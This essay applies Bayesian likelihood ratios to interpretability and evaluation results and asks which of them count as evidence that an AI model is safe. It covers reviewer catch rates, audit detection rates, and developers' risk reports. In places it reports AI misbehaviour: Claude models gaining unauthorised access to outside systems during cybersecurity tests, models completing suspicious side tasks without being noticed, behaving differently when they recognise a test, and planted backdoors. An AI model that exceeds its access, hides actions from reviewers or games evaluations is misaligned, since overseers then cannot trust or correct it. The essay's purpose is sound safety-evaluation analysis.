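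The conclusion reverses again when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a model that is right 90% of the time presents the same trade-off as the original experiment, where half the answers were wrong and both mistakes cost 25 cents. An artificial error rate of 50% can therefore reasonably represent a setting where errors are rare but serious, provided that people in that setting stay as alert to errors as the participants were, which is harder when nine answers in ten are right.

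## Which measures count as safety evidence

A result is evidence that an AI system is safe to the extent that a safe system is more likely than an unsafe one to produce it. If an unsafe system would be just as likely to produce a faithful explanation, a stable heat map or a high trust rating, that result gives a regulator no reason to change her view of whether the system will cause harm.

### The discrimination test

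"Safe" here means trustworthy with respect to a stated contract, such as being right about nine patients in ten at hospital B. If $E$ is the result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid E)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{safe})}{P(E\mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the system is safe unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the regulator initially thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe, a result with a ratio of 10 raises her estimate to 91%.

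Suppose an engineer at hospital B receives an X-ray classifier. She knows that the classifier is either the marker rule or the neural network that recognises pneumonia from the lungs, but she doesn't know which.

| Possible result | Marker rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 90% of patients at hospital A | Yes | Yes |
| Output survives slight pixel noise | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation describes it accurately | Yes | Yes |
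| Diagnosis stays the same when she covers the marker | No | Yes |
| Right about 90% of patients at hospital B | No | Yes |

The first three results have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they give her no evidence either way, no matter how many times she repeats them. Either of the last two would settle the question.

The case against many claims of increased trustworthiness then has two premises and a conclusion:

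1. A result is safety evidence only if it is likelier for a safe system than for an unsafe one.
2. Some of the measures in interpretability papers come out equally well for safe and unsafe systems.
3. Good results on those measures are therefore not safety evidence by themselves.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the rules of probability, but applying it requires deciding which unsafe systems to consider. For example, 90% accuracy at hospital A is strong evidence that a classifier isn't guessing at random, but no evidence that it isn't using the marker rule. A paper that claims to show safety should therefore list the faults its result would have exposed.

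Nobody has a representative sample of unsafe language models from which to estimate these probabilities, so researchers plant faults in models and count how often a method finds them. The auditing games showed that those rates change with how researchers plant the fault.

Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would together multiply the odds by almost 14. But ten questionnaires provide little more evidence than one if the same polished interface influences the answers to all of them, because their results are not independent.

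A measure can also stop distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones once developers train for it. Cotra (2026) raises this concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* about alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. Companies report the scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. If it did, a model with dangerous goals would pass as easily as one without them.

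The second premise is an empirical claim, and "equally" is usually a slight exaggeration. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, 88% of the law students who saw a carefully chosen explanation would have trusted a classifier that secretly used race and gender. Even if every student would trust a sound classifier, a student's trust would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.88, or 1.14, which would raise an even chance that the classifier is sound to 53%.

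Only 9.1% of the students who saw the classifier's real rules trusted it. A "yes" from that group could have a likelihood ratio as high as 11, which would raise the same even chance to 92%. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten students. But both groups answered the same question, and the answer was informative only when the explanation had exposed the fault. Trust ratings can therefore be useful evidence, but their value depends on what people have seen, which a paper leaves out if it reports only the ratings.

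### Explanations as a step towards other evidence

Someone could accept both premises and still object that explanations lead people to evidence they would otherwise never collect. For example, the engineer at hospital B may not think of covering the marker until a heat map highlights it.

This is true, which is why the conclusion includes the words "by themselves". An explanation's fidelity and its content are separate pieces of evidence. If the engineer knows only that a heat map is faithful, she can't tell which classifier she has. She can be almost certain once she also sees that the map is bright over the marker.

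Fidelity determines how strong the evidence from a map's content is. Suppose one method produces a map that is bright over the lungs for 95% of X-rays if the classifier uses the lungs, and for 5% if it uses the marker. One such map then has a likelihood ratio of 19. Another method tends to highlight the middle of the image whatever the classifier does, so its figures are 95% and 90%, for a ratio of 1.06. The two maps could look identical, so a radiologist can't tell without a fidelity test whether a map is strong evidence or almost none.

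"Necessary" is harder to defend. The engineer might have suspected the marker anyway, and in the cases Karvonen and colleagues checked, language models could often guess the cause of a strange behaviour without seeing inside the model. The result of covering the marker is equally good evidence wherever she got the idea. An interpretability tool deserves credit if it leads auditors to tests they would have missed. Researchers can measure how much more likely this makes them to find a fault when there is one.

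### Applying the test to each measure

| Measure | What a good score can support | What a safety claim needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | People are willing to use the system | Proof that ratings fall when the system gets worse |
| Human agreement | Readers can understand and dispute the stated reasons | A fidelity test, and a check that changing those reasons changes the output |
| Robustness of the explanation | The explanation is not an accident of noise or a random seed | A fidelity test |
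| Robustness of the output | Changes of the tested kind will not alter the output | Correct outputs to begin with, and tests of the changes expected in use |
| Fidelity | The explanation describes the model on inputs like those tested | A judgement that the mechanism is acceptable where people will use the model |
| Simulatability | Observers can foresee the model's outputs on similar cases | A separate score for the mistakes they foresee, and the power to prevent them |
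| Accuracy on a task | The model performs well on average in the tested setting | Cases from the place of use, and enough of them to reveal rare failures |
| Appropriate reliance | The person and the model together avoid the tested kinds of mistake | Realistic mistakes, reviewers and workloads |

A measure that is indirect evidence under one contract can be direct evidence under another. If the contract is that stickers on a road sign must not change how a car reads it, the robustness of the output is what the regulator needs to know. If the contract is that a rejected loan applicant must receive a reason she can act on, it covers both whether people understand the explanation and the explanation's fidelity. But the robustness and understanding scores would provide very little evidence about whether the car stops for pedestrians or whether the bank's default rate will rise.

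The value of human agreement as evidence also depends on how the explanation was chosen. A faithful saliency map is more likely to highlight the lungs if the X-ray classifier is sound, so overlap with a radiologist's outline is evidence of soundness, provided nobody chose the map for that overlap. In the bail study, the researchers deliberately picked features that people would find acceptable, which made the agreement worthless as evidence. A regulator should ask whether the developer saw several explanations and submitted the most attractive one.

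Accuracy on cases from the setting where a model will be used comes closest to direct evidence of safety, but only for failures common enough to appear in the test. A model that fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses would pass 1,000 random tests without a failure about 90% of the time. A clean result is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely from a model that never fails as from this one. Testers would need about 30,000 clean tests to raise that ratio to 20. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

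### When a human reviewer is the safeguard

Appropriate reliance has a special place in the table because a person sometimes stands between the model and the harm. The contract then covers the person and the model together, and the reviewer's ability to catch errors is itself a safety property. Suppose a model produces $N$ outputs, a share $p$ of them are harmful, and the reviewer accepts a share $F$ of the harmful ones. The expected number that get through is

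$$N \times p \times F.$$

If a coding model proposes 10,000 changes a month and 20 of them are harmful, a reviewer who accepts half of the harmful ones lets ten through. An explanation that lowers $F$ from one half to one quarter halves the harm without changing the model. But if an explanation makes the reviewer more likely to accept any change, it increases the harm, even if it is perfectly faithful. In this setting, the experiments on overtrust are direct safety evidence about the whole system, and a rise in acceptance of wrong outputs is a safety failure.

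Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action. When a person does such a review, the developer should know the reviewer's value of $F$.

Reviewers' ability to catch harmful outputs is hard to measure, partly because such outputs are rare. If the reviewer in the example catches 15 of the 20 harmful changes but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, she raises about 33 false alarms for every harmful change she catches. A reviewer in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong doesn't have to stay alert through so many false alarms.

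A misaligned model's errors would also not be random. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks during normal work without attracting attention, when researchers explicitly told it to do so. A reviewer who catches most accidental mistakes might catch few harmful changes that were meant to be hidden. To estimate how often she would miss them, researchers would have to give her some that a capable model had written to escape notice.

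Most studies of overtrust used laypeople or online workers. Auditors of advanced models are usually experts, and there are good reasons to expect them to do better. Experts know more about typical faults and can check an answer faster. Auditors are also looking for faults, and in the apartment experiments a simple warning about an unusual case removed any clear harm from showing people the model's weights.

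But experts overrelied too, including the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues and the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues. Even an expert auditor with an hour to judge a long proof or a change to thousands of lines of code may be in much the same position as the people who judged answers to physics questions they couldn't solve.

The lay studies are therefore a good reason not to assume that explanations make expert review safer, but we can't reliably use them to estimate how many errors an expert would miss. Researchers could measure that directly by hiding known errors in experts' ordinary work, with and without the explanations, and counting how many the experts catch.

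### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have one. A search that catches 30% of faults and never raises a false alarm would clear 970 models, 70 of them faulty, so the chance of a fault after a clean search is still 7.2%. A search that catches 90% would clear 910 models, 10 of them faulty, and the chance falls to 1.1%.

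| Faults the search would catch | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1% |

The likelihood ratio grows fastest when the detection rate is already high. Raising the detection rate from 30% to 60% less than doubles the ratio, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the ratio by ten.

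The detection rate depends on how much of the model the search covers and how reliably it recognises faults there. A tool that recognises every fault in what it reads, but can read only 30% of a model's relevant features, detects no more faults than one that reads everything and recognises 30% of faults. An auditor using the first tool can also easily forget the unread 70%, because every feature she examines will have a clear and accurate explanation.

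Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions miss different faults. Seven independent searches that each catch 30% of faults would together catch about 92%, but if a tool can never detect the same 70% of faults, running it seven times would leave the regulator at 7.2%. Using different tools, prompts and auditors is therefore more useful than running one tool more times.

False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is sound. If the 30% search reports faults in 20% of sound models, fewer sound models pass, and the chance of a fault after a clean search is 8.9%.

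Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly", and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. A developer who reports that a search found no faults should therefore say which parts of the model and which kinds of input the search covered, what share of planted faults the same method finds, and how often it flags a sound model. If the developer doesn't know the detection rate, the regulator has to average her own estimates. If she thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely, she should treat the finding as if the detection rate were 60%.

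Coverage can fail for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident.

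Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Its breadth is reassuring, and finding the known incidents was a sensible check, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so they may share features that made them all easy to find.

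### Whether trust needs interpretability at all

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, but gradually learn to trust the device.

Shen reduces trust in an AI system to expectations about its behaviour under a contract. He calls the evidence for such expectations behaviour certificates, each of which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. He then ranks the access a person may have to a model:

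| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she doesn't know the model exists |
| 1 | Run it in a limited way |
| 2 | Run it at will on any task and data |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand its inner workings |

Someone with level 2 access can test the model on whatever the contract covers, which is enough to evaluate trust without the additional understanding at level 3.

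To show that understanding isn't sufficient, Shen imagines a person who can understand a model but not run it. She might be able to work out how a simple model behaves. But programmers test large programs even though they can read every line, and the only way to determine what some programs do is to run them. Scientists likewise demand trials of a new drug, however good the theory behind it.

The argument that understanding isn't sufficient is convincing, and the experiments on reading activations support it. The argument that understanding isn't necessary works in principle but leaves out the difficulty of choosing which inputs to test. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an auditor with level 2 access could discover this by typing the phrase, but she has no reason to try it. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort. He also rightly treats a model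 as a fixed function from inputs to outputs, but such a function can still give good outputs on inputs that look like tests and bad outputs on others.

Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at exposing failures. If an explanation shows that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, that is enough to predict that the classifier will fail on pictures without spoons. But he says dozens of findings that a model has learned "the right things" don't establish that it will perform well. The discrimination test explains the difference. Dependence on spoons is nearly decisive evidence of a flaw because a sound classifier would almost never have it. An unsound classifier could easily have dozens of sensible features as well as the one that causes harm, so finding sensible features barely changes the odds that a classifier is sound.

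He also wants developers to prepare behaviour certificates for users, as lawyers present evidence to a jury, because users may not know what to do with an interpretable model. The comparison is useful, but a jury hears from two sides, and a developer who selects the evidence for its own model has no opponent. Someone else therefore needs enough access to look for evidence the developer left out.

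Barez and colleagues argue for examining models' internals on the grounds that red-teaming and training on human feedback are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while keeping a different goal. Passing a behavioural test does little to distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one, because both would pass, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Their internal computations should differ, so a tool that could detect the difference would provide evidence that no number of behavioural tests could.

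The Claude incidents show that behaviour can leave open whether a model is safe. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. According to the critic, Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. The misconfiguration explains how the models got internet access, but a safe model would have had the same access as an unsafe one. It matters much more whether the models believed that the systems they attacked were real. Their actions alone may not reveal this, but a reliable way of reading their beliefs would.

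This argument shows that such a tool would be valuable, but it doesn't show that one exists. Barez and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, most tools that read the model's internals added little or nothing, and on AuditBench's hardest models no tool added much to ordinary chat.

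Pragmatists judge each interpretability tool by its results, without arguing about what interpretability is for. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as oriented towards proxy tasks, and contrast it with an "ambitious" approach that aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. A pragmatist would ask whether a tool helps auditors find more faults in a model, and would not mind if the tool's explanations were incomplete.

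That is the right standard for safety evidence because it measures how much a tool improves the likelihood ratio. Its weakness is that planted faults are only a proxy, so a tool could do well on the available ones and still fail on the deceptive model that motivated the work. Pragmatists should therefore use several kinds of planted fault and give the most weight to those that are hard to find with ordinary testing.

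### Interpretability in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses these methods to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that it would pursue flexibly across different situations and try to conceal. The argument has the same parts as Bayes' rule. The prior is that, according to the report, models trained in the usual way are relatively unlikely to have such goals. The evidence is that an assessment found no sign of them. This result would be improbable if the goals existed, because the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

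Interpretability contributes to all of these. A limited amount of work on the internals of recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 left Anthropic "further reassured" about its starting assumption. The assessment included interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Anthropic listed exploratory interpretability work as support for the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment.

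The argument depends most on the claim about hiding. With a 10% prior chance of dangerous goals, a clean assessment would lower that chance to 0.6% if a model with such goals had a 5% chance of hiding them, but only to 5.3% if it had a 50% chance. Anthropic's evidence includes attempts to train misaligned models on purpose. Most of these models were inconsistent or readily admitted to lying, and one with a hidden objective needed intensive additional training before it stopped confessing. This suggests that an accidentally misaligned model would be easy to catch, but the experiments mostly used models less capable than Opus 4.6.

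Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic found that this moderately affected its behaviour. The company cited interpretability tools, better tests and real use as reasons to think that this effect was not hiding important problems. METR (2026), which reviewed the sabotage report in March, disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

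Anthropic was more cautious about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It knew of no way to rule this out fully, and expected narrow faults, such as a backdoor planted in the training data, to be especially hard to catch. It also disclosed that a business simulation not meant to test alignment had revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the core assessment had not led it to expect. This is small but direct evidence that the assessment's coverage was incomplete, and more developers should publish such misses.

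The August report extends the argument to newer models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. It describes each ground on its own as making such a misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

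Several moderate grounds can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Four that each tripled the odds would together multiply them by 81. But the experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a fault in them, and the current assessment depends on much the same ability. If models can recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists as a limitation, both grounds become weaker.

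METR reviewed this part of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

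On the discrimination test, they doubted the assessment would have looked very different for a misaligned model. Limited capability is better evidence for now, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in this respect whatever its goals are. Unlike evidence about goals, it loses value as models improve, and developers will then need assessments with a known, high detection rate.

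Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the models or the interpretability findings themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. A developer with a veto is more likely to block criticism than praise, which is a reason to discount the review's agreement that risk is low slightly more than its criticism of the methods.
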